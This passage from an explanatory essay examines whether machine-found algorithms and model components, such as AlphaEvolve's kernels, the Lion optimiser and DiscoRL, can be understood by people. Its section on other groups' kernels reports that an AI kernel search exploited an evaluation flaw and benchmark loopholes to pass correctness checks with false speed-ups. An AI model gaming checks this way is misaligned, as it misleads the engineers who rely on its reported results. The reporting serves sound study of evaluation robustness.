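The rule can't put a job on an unsuitable machine, because it only ranks machines that Borg has already found suitable. AlphaEvolve evaluated candidate rules in a simulator that replayed past workloads. Google's engineers then tested the chosen rule on recent workloads that the search hadn't used, introduced it across all their data centres, and measured an average saving of 0.7%. By May 2025 the rule had been running for more than a year, according to Google DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025). Neither account names the people who reviewed the rule.

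The alternative was to use deep reinforcement learning to train a neural network to choose the machines. Novikov and colleagues write that they preferred AlphaEvolve because its code performed better and was easier to interpret, debug, predict and deploy. They give no figures for the comparison. The formula is easier to debug because, if jobs start to pile up on the wrong machines, an engineer can put the numbers into it, see which term is responsible and change that term. A network's choice would depend on many learned weights, with no single term to inspect.

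Readable code doesn't have to be simple, though. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains that AlphaEvolve can use a program's length or complexity to keep its collection of programs varied, which is different from preferring short ones. Users who want simple programs can have a language model grade each program's simplicity and add the grade to its score. Novikov and colleagues mention this option but don't say whether they used it for the scheduling rule.

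### Why tile sizes matter

The second result concerns a kernel, a small program that carries out one operation on a chip. This kernel multiplies matrices when Google trains its Gemini models. AlphaEvolve changed only the rule for cutting the matrices into blocks, or tiles, and kept the arithmetic the same.

Tiles matter because a chip has a large, slow memory and a small, fast one. Suppose we multiply two 8×8 matrices with the schoolbook method, which takes 512 multiplications, and we cut each matrix into t×t tiles. To compute one tile of the answer, the kernel fetches a row of tiles from the first matrix and a column of tiles from the second, one pair at a time, and adds up their products. The fast memory has to hold three tiles at a time, one from each input and one for the running total.

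| Tile size | Numbers fetched from slow memory | Numbers held in fast memory |
|---|---|---|
| 1×1 | 1,024 | 3 |
| 2×2 | 512 | 12 |
| 4×4 | 256 | 48 |
| 8×8 | 128 | 192 |

Doubling the tile size halves the traffic, because the kernel uses each number it fetches twice as many times. If the fast memory holds 100 numbers, 8×8 tiles don't fit, and 4×4 is the best of the four sizes.

To avoid waiting, a real kernel may fetch the next pair of tiles while it works on the current pair. With 4×4 tiles, it then needs room for 80 numbers, which still fit in the 100 places. But if the operation running alongside it occupies 30 of those places, the 80 numbers no longer fit, and smaller tiles may be faster.

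The best tile size for the chip's multiplication unit can also differ from the best size for its memory. For example, suppose a unit that only handles 4×4 blocks is used to multiply two 10×10 matrices. Tiles of 5×5 divide the matrices evenly, and the kernel fetches 400 numbers. But the unit has to pad each tile to 8×8 with zeros, so the eight tile products take 8 × 512 = 4,096 multiplications. With 4×4 tiles, the kernel pads each matrix to 12×12 and fetches 864 numbers, but does only 27 × 64 = 1,728 multiplications. The faster tile size depends on whether the chip is slower at fetching or at multiplying.

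A kernel can be easy to read but hard to explain. A tiling rule might consist of a few lines that assign a tile size to each range of matrix sizes. The reason for a particular tile size depends on several factors that Novikov and colleagues list: the shapes that suit the multiplication unit, its memory capacity, the memory that surrounding operations need, any extra operations merged into the kernel, and details of the compiler. Thompson's circuit also depended on its hardware, but its behaviour was tied to one piece of silicon, whereas a tiling rule affects only speed, since every choice of tiles gives the same product apart from rounding.

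The researchers collected the matrix sizes that users of the kernel needed. They timed candidate rules on TPUs with half of these sizes during the search and kept the other half for a final test. The kernel ran 23% faster on average with the new rule than with the one experts had designed, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. AlphaEvolve also reduced the engineering time to days, from several months according to the white paper and from weeks according to the announcement.

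Google uses the rule in production, but neither document includes it or explains what it does differently from the experts' rule. Tests on unseen sizes are good evidence that the rule works for this kernel on these chips, but they don't show which parts an engineer should keep for a new chip with different memory.

### Editing what a compiler wrote

Attention is the operation that lets a language model relate each word in a text to the others. Its standard fast implementation, FlashAttention, is a kernel that Google's programmers write in a high-level language. The XLA compiler translates the kernel in stages, each adding detail about how the hardware will do the work. The code at each stage is called an *intermediate representation*. AlphaEvolve edited this code directly, for one configuration of a model that Google runs on GPUs.

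People seldom write or edit intermediate representations. A programmer might write "scale every number in x and add y", which the compiler might turn into instructions to reserve memory, fetch 128 numbers from one address, multiply them, store them at another and move on to the next 128. The variable names that showed what the numbers mean may be gone. Novikov and colleagues note that this text exists for debugging and that the compiler had already optimised it heavily.

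Compiler output is harder to explain than a program written by a person, in which each part usually has a purpose that a comment often states. A reader of compiler output has to work out the purpose from the instructions. AlphaEvolve's edits are also easily lost, because if someone changes the original program and compiles it again, the compiler will produce new code without them. To keep the improvement, engineers have to work out the general idea behind an edit and build it into the compiler or the original program. AlphaDev's researchers did something similar when they translated its machine code back into C++. Novikov and colleagues mention building the edits into compilers as a possibility.

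The checks were stricter here than for most machine-written kernels. During the search, the evaluator compared each version with the original on random inputs. Human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for every possible input. They could hardly have done this without understanding what the edits do, so Google probably has an internal description of them. But the white paper doesn't describe the edits, and confirming that both versions give the same answer doesn't explain why the new one is 32% faster.

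### A circuit with fewer bits

The last result is a change to an arithmetic circuit in the part of a TPU that multiplies matrices. AlphaEvolve edited the circuit's description in Verilog, the language hardware engineers normally use, to reduce the circuit's area and power consumption. The white paper's only explanation is that the edit removed unnecessary bits.

A circuit can include bits it doesn't need. Suppose a circuit adds four numbers between 0 and 15. The sum is at most 60, which fits in six bits. If the designer allowed eight, the top two would always be zero, and the circuit would work just as well without them. AlphaDev's swap move saved an instruction in a similar way.

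TPU designers confirmed that AlphaEvolve's version still worked, and Google included it in a forthcoming chip. The software that turns Verilog into a physical layout had independently found the same saving. This makes the discovery less impressive, but it suggests that established methods of reasoning about circuits are enough to justify the change.

A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) quoted the company's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, on a circuit design "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that Google had built it into its next generation of TPUs. The post doesn't describe the design. Dean may well have meant a different one from the 2025 circuit, since "counterintuitive" would be an odd word for removing bits that do nothing. If experienced engineers found the design surprising, their account of why it works would be especially useful.

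The 2026 post lists more savings of this kind. AlphaEvolve took two days, instead of months, to find better rules for deciding what to keep in a cache (a small store of recently used data). It also reduced unnecessary writing in Spanner, Google's database, by 20%, and helped find compiler strategies that cut the space needed to store software by nearly 9%. The post includes no code or explanation for any of these results. According to an update to *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud* (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, 2025), the system has been generally available to customers since July 2026, so more such results will come from companies that have little reason to publish their code.

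Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, tried to assess the engineering results soon after the first announcement, in *Some comments on AlphaEvolve* (2025). He found them impressive but wrote that "not enough information is given" to evaluate them in depth, and added that he wasn't an expert in these areas. He also saw no sign that AlphaEvolve had written code in any language other than Python. The white paper does mention Verilog and compiler output, but this was easy to miss because none of that code was published.

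### Kernels from other groups

Many other groups now use language models to write kernels, mostly in CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming GPUs. They usually test them on KernelBench, a collection of 250 tasks that range from single operations to complete networks. *CudaForge* (2025), which presents a system that improves kernels using hardware feedback, describes how the benchmark works. Each task comes with a reference program in PyTorch, a widely used neural network library. A new kernel counts as correct if it compiles and its outputs match the reference's on all test cases, and its score is its speed divided by the reference's.

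In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which it said could produce kernels 10 to 100 times as fast as ordinary PyTorch. Lange and other researchers at the company released the kernels with their report, and outsiders who examined them soon failed to reproduce the speed-ups. Import AI (2025), a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, credits a Twitter user who looked at some of the kernels with finding the problem. In a statement quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), Sakana AI then acknowledged that the search had found a flaw in the evaluation code that let kernels avoid the correctness check in a number of cases.

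Seven months later, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) examined the benchmark in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*. They ran a new system on 200 of its tasks and got an average speed-up of 3.13 times, which fell to 1.49 times when they excluded the tasks with loopholes. Both averages come from the new run and don't correct the February figures. Some kernels had passed every test with false speed-ups of 50 to 120 times.

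Some loopholes came from the tasks. For instance, a test has to tolerate small rounding errors, so a kernel that returns only zeros will pass if all the correct outputs are smaller than the tolerance. Other kernels skipped work that didn't affect the results for the test inputs. KernelBench tries only one configuration of inputs per task, so a kernel can pass without being correct in general, and passing doesn't count as being checked in the sense used for the other outputs.

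Lange and colleagues built a stricter benchmark that varies the inputs and starting conditions. Before running a kernel, they also had language models check it for faults, which worked 73% to 82% of the time, depending on the kind of fault. On the new benchmark, their best kernels were up to 2.5 times as fast as PyTorch.

They attribute part of the genuine gains to *fusion*, which combines several operations into one kernel. Suppose a program doubles a million numbers and then adds 1 to each. Two separate kernels would each read and write a million numbers, making four million transfers. A fused kernel reads each number once, does both steps and writes the result, making two million. If memory is the bottleneck, the fused kernel should run about twice as fast. This is a proper explanation because an engineer could have predicted the gain and can confirm the reduced traffic with a profiler,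 a program that records what the chip is doing.

Another way to explain a kernel's speed is to compare it with the best the hardware allows. Engineers call this limit the speed of light, and *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) uses such limits to guide language models that write kernels. In the earlier 8×8 example, a chip that can do 100 multiplications and fetch 20 numbers per microsecond would need at least 5.1 microseconds for the 512 multiplications and at least 6.4 to fetch the 128 input numbers. No schoolbook kernel could therefore take less than 6.4 microseconds. With 4×4 tiles, fetching alone takes 12.8, so a kernel that runs in 13 microseconds is slow because of its memory traffic. The comparison identifies the bottleneck and shows how much room for improvement is left, but it doesn't explain why one detailed arrangement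 of instructions is faster than another.

These explanations also go out of date. According to the 2026 study, newer versions of PyTorch and Nvidia's software can change which library kernels PyTorch selects and how fast they run. A reported speed-up therefore depends on the software and chip used at the time, as well as on the kernel itself.

The same study compared its kernels with Sakana AI's archive of about 30,000 kernels. For each of 59 tasks, the researchers took the fastest kernel recorded as correct and ran an automated review of it. If the kernel exploited a loophole or relied only on PyTorch's own operations, they rejected it and reviewed the next fastest. Checking whether a kernel was valid therefore partly meant asking why it was fast, whereas a matrix multiplication scheme can be checked without asking that.

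### Fifty-two times faster, without the changes

Anthropic gives each new Claude model the same task. The model receives code that trains a small AI model and must make that code run as fast as possible while still passing a fixed set of correctness checks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4 achieved an average speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and that Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach a speed-up of 4 times.

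Anthropic warns that the multiple depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code was and doesn't represent a speed-up of real training. Comparing the models with each other and with a person is more informative because all of them started from the same code.

The article doesn't describe the changes that made the code faster. They could be ordinary changes that an engineer might recognise, since speed-ups multiply and six changes that each double the speed would give a factor of 64. They could also depend on each other, so that none helps much alone, which would make the final program much harder to analyse. The factor of 52 is consistent with both possibilities. The task would be a good test of explanation because it has a fixed starting point and a series of successively faster versions, so one could list the changes and measure each one's contribution.

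In Anthropic's view, good code must work and also be understandable enough for another engineer to build on. Many of its staff thought Claude's code was harder to build on than human code in late 2025 and roughly as easy by mid-2026, though they didn't all agree. One employee described days when "everything breaks and I don't understand why".

### The limit set by reviewing time

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase. The company reports that human review has become a bottleneck. An automated reviewer now reads every proposed change, and Anthropic estimates that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website.

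The best measurements of what happens to code review come from an unnamed company that makes customer-support software. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which a colleague normally reads before it is added. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at the company from January 2024 to April 2026.

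| | Before the goal | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median size in lines | 35 | 61 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

For every 100 pull requests before, there were now about 310, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times its earlier level. Of these pull requests, the number with a written human comment rose from 39 to about 65, so people were doing more careful reviewing. But the number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99. The typical reviewer wrote comments on about three pull requests a month throughout, while silent approvals roughly doubled.

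He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. Developers didn't undo a larger share of changes, and fixes didn't follow AI-written changes unusually often. But these measures are coarse and miss problems that appear slowly, such as code that is hard to modify. The size of the productivity gain is uncertain because the study covers a single company that was unusually keen on AI, and its developers chose when to start using the tools. The fall in human review is a simple count that doesn't depend on the productivity estimate.

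Automated review can do part of the work of finding errors, but it doesn't teach anyone at the company how the code works. The problem is worse for kernels, which take longer to understand than most business software. If a specialist needed one hour for each of the 30,000 kernels in Sakana AI's archive, reading them all would take about 15 working years. In practice, people will read the few that matter most, as Google's experts did with the attention kernel. He et al. leave open how much a person should have to understand before code goes into use.

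## Whether these cases predict that machine-designed model components would be legible

AlphaEvolve's kernels change how fast Google can train a model, but a similar search can also design a *model component*, such as a layer or an optimiser. A component is *legible* if a competent person could say what it does, why it works and when it would fail. People have explained many machine-found algorithms, but this only partly supports the prediction that machine-designed components would be legible. It gives good reason to expect that people could read what a short component computes, weaker reason to expect that they could say why it improves training, and hardly any reason to expect that they would understand the resulting network.

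### Three questions about one component

To understand a component, a person has to know what its code computes, why it makes training better or faster, and what a trained network does with it. A faster kernel that computes the same function as the old one leaves the trained network the same apart from rounding, so the network is as easy or hard to understand as before. A new layer or update rule changes the network itself, so a person also has to work out what the trained network does with it.

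Two training rules can produce models that agree on the training data but differ on other inputs. For example, a model with two weights, u and v, multiplies its first input by u and its second by v, then adds the results. Both weights start at 0, and the only training example has inputs 1 and 3 and the correct output 4. Ordinary gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its input, so v changes three times as fast as u, and training ends at u = 0.4 and v = 1.2. A rule that uses only the sign of each gradient changes both weights equally and ends at u = v = 1. Both models output 4 on the training example. Given the inputs 3 and 1, the first model outputs 2.4 and the second outputs 4.

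Someone could understand both update rules perfectly without examining what either trained model does. A model with two weights is easy to inspect, but a large language model has billions.

Nearly all the earlier cases concern what the code computes. AlphaDev's sorting routine and the matrix schemes each have a fixed task, and explaining them meant showing why they do it correctly in fewer steps. Explaining the kernels and Google's scheduling rule also means showing why the code performs well, and the published explanations of that are less thorough. None of these cases required people to work out how a machine-found component had changed a network's behaviour.

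Neuroscientists separate questions in a similar way. David Marr proposed that one can study a brain by asking what it computes, what steps and representations it uses, and which physical parts carry out those steps. A 2024 paper by He, Achterberg and colleagues recommends this scheme for neural networks and illustrates it with a cash register. The register adds numbers, it may do so one decimal digit at a time with carrying, and either gears or a chip can perform the steps. Knowing one of these doesn't tell you the others. Marr's levels all describe a finished system, though, so they mainly divide up the question of what a trained network does and leave open why a component helps training.

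### Arguments for and against the inference

One reason for optimism is that a search produces an exact output that people can test. They can change one part and run the output again to see what that part does. They can also change the search, as FunSearch's developers did when they rewarded clearer programs. Many outputs turned out to be simpler than they looked. One line of algebra explains AlphaDev's swap move, people could see a symmetry in FunSearch's code by reading it, and two terms generate all 48 in AlphaEvolve's matrix multiplication scheme.

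The strongest counterargument is that a neural network is also written down exactly, as a list of weights, and is still hard to understand. Model components also take much longer to test. A sorting routine can be tested in nanoseconds, but finding out what one line of an optimiser contributes to a large model may take a whole training run.

Sceptics can also point out that a sorting routine has an exact specification, to put every list in order, while an optimiser has only benchmark scores. An optimiser's effect may depend on the data and model size. The closest precedents are FunSearch's bin-packing heuristics, which also depended on the data. Specialists had to run experiments to explain one of them.

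However, people can sometimes supply a missing specification later, as they did for the optimiser Lion. Components designed by people have the same weakness. Muon, a hand-designed optimiser that has done well in training large models, had little theory behind it when engineers introduced it. The fair comparison for machine-designed components is therefore with parts that people already use without fully understanding.

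Selection is the hardest objection to measure. Suppose a laboratory's searches produce 100 useful outputs and its staff can explain 20 of them. If it publishes 15 of the explained outputs and 5 of the others, 75% of the published outputs will have explanations, although the true share is 20%. Google published the one-line scheduling rule but did not publish the kernels. Publication doesn't always favour explained outputs, though, since AlphaTensor's developers released thousands of matrix schemes that nobody had explained. Selection can also improve legibility, because developers who want legible components can pick the simple ones. How often they would do so depends on how much performance they would lose.

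Researchers disagree about what to expect. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, hope to make trained networks more trustworthy by automatically converting what they have learned into ordinary code. Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, compare several ways for machines to design training rules. They call rules in the form of neural networks "almost completely uninterpretable" and rules that a language model writes as code highly interpretable. On this view, a component's legibility depends more on its form than on whether a machine designed it. Lion and a later rule called DiscoRL can be used to test this.

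### Lion, an optimiser in a few lines

An optimiser is the rule that uses gradients to change a network's weights. *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, February 2023) described a new one found by a search at Google. The search started from AdamW, the standard optimiser, written as a short program. It then inserted, deleted and changed lines built from 45 mathematical functions. It scored each candidate by using it to train a small model, which took up to 20 minutes on one chip. Each run generated 200,000 to 300,000 programs.

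At the end of a run, about 70% of the lines in a program had no effect on its result, and software could remove these automatically. What remained of the best program still looked odd. With g for the gradient and v for a running average of past gradients, it did the following for each weight:

- limit g to a certain range and take its arcsine
- set m to 0.101g + 0.899v
- set v to 1.109m − 0.109g
- divide m by the square root of m²
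- add 0.4602 times the weight, and multiply by the learning rate to get the change in the weight
- compute a hyperbolic cosine that nothing later uses

Chen, Liang and colleagues simplified this by hand. Dividing m by the square root of m² leaves only its sign, 1 or −1. They deleted the cosine because it did nothing, and the arcsine and the limit because the results were no worse without them. The two averaging steps combine into one, since substituting the formula for m into the formula for v gives 0.997v + 0.003g. They rounded the constants before combining them and got 0.99v + 0.01g, which averages over roughly 100 steps instead of 330.

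Lion is the result. Here m is the running average, w is a weight, η is the learning rate, and λ is the strength of *weight decay*, which pulls weights towards zero.

- c = 0.9m + 0.1g
- new w = w − η(sign(c) + λw)
- new m = 0.99m + 0.01g

Any programmer can read Lion's program, so what it computes was clear from the start. But people helped produce the readable version, and they changed the program as well as restating it. The search also found other algorithms, and the researchers chose Lion for its simplicity and low memory use as well as its performance.

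Explaining why Lion works was harder. The memory saving is easy to explain, because Lion stores one running average per weight and AdamW stores two. To explain its accuracy, Chen, Liang and colleagues suggested that taking signs adds noise, which stops a network from fitting its training data too closely. They reported an image model that had a higher training error with Lion than with AdamW but was 2% more accurate on new images. In their experiments, Lion's advantage shrank when each step used fewer than 64 examples, and on some large language and image-text datasets the difference from AdamW was not statistically significant.

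### What theorists added

A fuller account came eight months later, in October 2023, with the first version of *Lion Secretly Solves Constrained Optimization, as Lyapunov Predicts*. In it, Chen, Liu and colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin showed that Lion minimises the loss while keeping every weight between −1/λ and 1/λ.

The bound follows from the update rule. Suppose a weight is larger than 1/λ. Then λw is more than 1, which outweighs the sign even when the sign is −1, so the weight shrinks. For a weight inside the range, we can rewrite the update as

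new w = (1 − ηλ)w + ηλ × (−sign(c)/λ).

The weight moves a small fraction ηλ of the way towards one end of its range, so it can't leave that range. This is a step of the Frank–Wolfe method, which dates from the 1950s and is used for constrained problems. With λ = 10, the weights should end up between −0.1 and 0.1, and in an image network that Chen, Liu and colleagues trained, they did within about 200 steps.

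Proving that Lion also minimises the loss within this range is harder, because its running average can make the loss rise for a while. The proof uses a quantity that combines the loss with the running average and never increases during training. The researchers say they found this quantity by working backwards "with some guesswork". They analyse training first as a continuous process and then as separate steps.

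This account predicts that weight decay will harm Lion's results once 1/λ is smaller than the largest weight the best solution needs. For example, the loss (x − 1.5)² + y² is lowest at x = 1.5. With λ = 0.5, x can go up to 1/λ = 2, so it reaches the minimum. With λ = 1.5, x stops at about 0.67, where the loss is about 0.69. When Chen, Liu and colleagues varied λ on an image task, the training loss did start to rise only once λ passed a certain value.

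The theory also covers a family of optimisers that replace Lion's sign function with other functions and have different bounds. *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints* (Chen, Li and Liu, 2025) shows that this family includes Muon, which treats the weights of a layer as a matrix. Muon's bound limits how much that matrix can stretch any vector. Explaining a machine-found optimiser therefore helped to explain one that people had designed. *LionMuon* (2026) uses the same theory to analyse a new optimiser that alternates between Lion and Muon steps. Muon's allowed region lies inside Lion's, so the Lion steps can reach solutions that Muon alone would exclude.

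None of this explains why Lion should beat AdamW. Chen, Li and Liu cite a 2024 result that AdamW also solves a constrained problem if it converges, so Lion isn't unusual in that respect. Lion's speed of convergence doesn't explain it either. *Convergence Rate Analysis of LION* (2024) proves that Lion's worst-case rate is the same as that of stochastic gradient descent, the simplest optimiser in common use. At this rate, halving the bound on the gradient takes 16 times as many steps. *Convergence Analysis of the Lion Optimizer in Centralized and Distributed Settings* (2025) proves a matching rate with fewer assumptions.

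Both proofs assume that η times λ times the number of steps is at most 1/2, which keeps the weights well away from the bound. With the constants in the program the search returned, that would allow only about 5,400 steps at the full learning rate, but Chen, Liang and colleagues trained some of their language models for 125,000 steps.

A separate search, reported in *Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025), also found an optimiser that uses signs. This suggests that signs are useful, at least in the 500-step training runs the search used, but it doesn't explain why.

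Within three years, people could explain what Lion does, what problem it solves and one way it fails, but only partly why it improves training. These theories don't address what a network trained with Lion does differently, which is a question about the network itself.

### DiscoRL, a rule stored in a network

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, such as a program that plays a game, by rewarding it for good results. An update rule determines how the agent changes in response to its experience. People usually write such rules as equations. Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind published DiscoRL, whose update rule is a neural network.

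Besides choosing actions, a DiscoRL agent makes extra predictions whose meaning nobody fixes in advance. The network that stores the rule, called the meta-network, turns these predictions and the rewards into the loss that the agent reduces. The meta-network starts with random weights. Many agents learn with it, each in its own environment, and the discovery procedure adjusts those weights in the direction that would have improved the agents' performance.

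The researchers trained one version, Disco57, on 57 Atari games and another, Disco103, on a larger set of environments. They report that DiscoRL matched or beat the best existing rules on several benchmarks, including games not used to discover it.

They also investigated what the extra predictions had come to mean. Some predicted large rewards, and others predicted how undecided the agent would be about its future actions. These findings were published with the rule, so this part of the explanation came without delay. But they are far from describing the rule itself. Many different rules could use a prediction that a large reward is coming, and nobody could rebuild DiscoRL from a list of what its predictions track.

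Disco103's parameters are public, so other people can experiment with it. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026) tests how it performs when an agent's partners are also learning, and compares it with MAPPO, a human-designed rule for multiple agents. The two behaved differently. To check whether poor settings caused the difference, the researchers did 432 training runs with different learning rates and levels of exploration. On two tasks, the best settings improved Disco103's score by only about 0.001 and 0.016, and neither gain was clearly different from zero. The researchers conclude that the behaviour is intrinsic to the rule.

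That is a reasonable conclusion for the settings tested, but it doesn't identify what in the rule causes the behaviour. One can delete the arcsine from Lion's code and see whether anything changes, but DiscoRL consists only of weights that each take part in many calculations, so it has no lines to delete.

Repeating the discovery with changes also takes a lot of compute. According to *GREMLIN* (2026), discovering Disco103 took 60 hours on 2,048 TPU cores. That study used the same procedure with much smaller agents, which observe short lists of numbers instead of images. Small versions like this could be a good place to look for an explanation, although the explanation might not apply to the full-size rule.

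### Why some learned rules can be rewritten

People can sometimes turn a rule stored in a network into a readable formula. *Discovered Policy Optimisation* (2022) trained a network to fill one gap in an otherwise known training method, then analysed what the network had learned and wrote down a formula that does a similar job. Both the network and the formula performed very well in the paper's experiments.

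The network had to fill a small, well-understood gap by supplying a *drift function*, which penalises an agent for changing its behaviour too much in one update. The function depends on the ratio r of an action's new probability to its old one, and on the advantage A, which measures how much better the action turned out than expected. In PPO, a widely used method designed by people, there is no penalty while r stays between, say, 0.8 and 1.2. If r is 1.5 and A is 2, the penalty is (1.5 − 1.2) × 2 = 0.6. A function of two numbers can be drawn as a surface, so a person can see its shape and look for a formula that matches.

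The theory behind the method also covers any drift function that is never negative and whose value and slope are both zero when the new behaviour equals the old. People therefore had guarantees for the learned rule before they knew what it looked like.

Goldie and colleagues tested how far this approach extends by using symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that reproduces a network's outputs. For the drift function, the formula worked about as well as the original network. The method struggled with an optimiser that has eight inputs and failed badly with OPEN, which has more inputs. They didn't try it on learned rules that keep a memory of earlier steps. A rule with 19 inputs and a window of 20 steps would need a formula in 380 variables.

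OPEN has only about 1,000 parameters, so the number of inputs seems to matter more than the size of the network. Even when the regression worked, the formulas tended to contain many constants that obscured what they did.

Goldie and colleagues also asked a language model to propose rules as code. These rules were the most readable, but the model couldn't make good use of all of OPEN's inputs. Some of its successful rules were close to the known methods it had started from. One was an optimiser very similar to Adam, on which AdamW is based. This fits the earlier pattern in which people most easily explained outputs that resembled something they already knew.

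The study rates networks best for rules with many inputs but worst for readability. If that holds generally, developers will have to give up some performance to keep components legible. The evidence is limited, because the researchers judged readability subjectively and trained each rule only once. The study also used o3-mini, a language model from early 2025, and newer models may write readable rules that use many more inputs.

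### Reading an algorithm out of a trained network

The earlier cases offer the least guidance on what a trained network does, but mathematicians have answered much of that question for one very small network. In *Discovering a Zeta Map Algorithm on Dyck Paths via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Huang, Jackson and Lee (2026) trained a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, on a problem in combinatorics. They then studied its internal workings and extracted an algorithm that they could prove correct.

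A Dyck path is a sequence of n steps up and n steps down that never goes below its starting level. The zeta map turns each Dyck path into another one, and no two paths give the same result. Mathematicians have known the map since the early 2000s and have several procedures for computing it.

Large transformers learned the map almost perfectly, so the researchers looked for the smallest design that still worked. They settled on one with a single layer for reading the input and another for writing the output. It has 339,716 parameters, and they trained it on paths with n = 13, of which there are 742,900.

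The most useful clue was attention, which shows the input steps the network uses to produce each output step. Attention started on steps at the highest level of the path, often moved to neighbouring down-steps, and skipped the up-steps. Blocking attention to all up-steps hardly reduced accuracy, which confirmed that the network didn't need direct access to them. A simple linear formula could also recover a step's level from the network's internal numbers with 84% accuracy.

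These clues suggested an algorithm in which markers start at the peaks of the path and move down both sides, one level per round. The output lists the steps in the order in which the markers reach them. This amounts to a short rule:

- List the steps by the level on which they end, from highest to lowest.
- Within a level, go from right to left.

For example, the steps of the path up, up, down, up, down, down end on levels 1, 2, 1, 2, 1 and 0. The steps ending on level 2 are up, up. Those ending on level 1, read from right to left, are down, down, up, and the one ending on level 0 is down. Joined in that order, they make the path up, up, down, down, up, down.

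Huang and colleagues proved that their algorithm gives the zeta map for every n, once one reads the result backwards and swaps ups and downs. Their description of the map may be less new than they suggest, because sweep maps, which other mathematicians introduced in 2015 and which they cite, also sort the steps of a path by level.

This was possible because the researchers knew the correct answer for every input, so they could generate all the training data they wanted and test any idea exactly. Mathematicians already used levels to describe Dyck paths, so the researchers also knew what to look for inside the network. And they could choose the smallest network that would do the task. A company that trains a language model chooses its network for performance, and there is no known formula for the right answer to most questions people ask the model.

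The proof also covers only the algorithm, not the network. Huang and colleagues say that the transformer seems to carry out a "fuzzy" version of the algorithm, and the 84% figure fits that. A user therefore couldn't learn from the theorem when the network would make a mistake.

Michaud and colleagues automated a similar process. Their program first finds the smallest network that performs a task perfectly. It then maps the network's internal states to whole numbers or bits and searches for short formulas that connect them. In a network trained to add binary numbers, the states fell into four clusters, one for each combination of an output bit and a carry bit. The program produced correct Python code for 32 of 62 simple tasks. The networks had solved all 62, because the researchers left out tasks that the networks couldn't learn perfectly.

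Huang and colleagues point out that even small networks with the same design and task can learn different internal solutions, depending on the random numbers with which training starts. People who worked out how one network uses a layer designed by a search might therefore have to start again with the next network.
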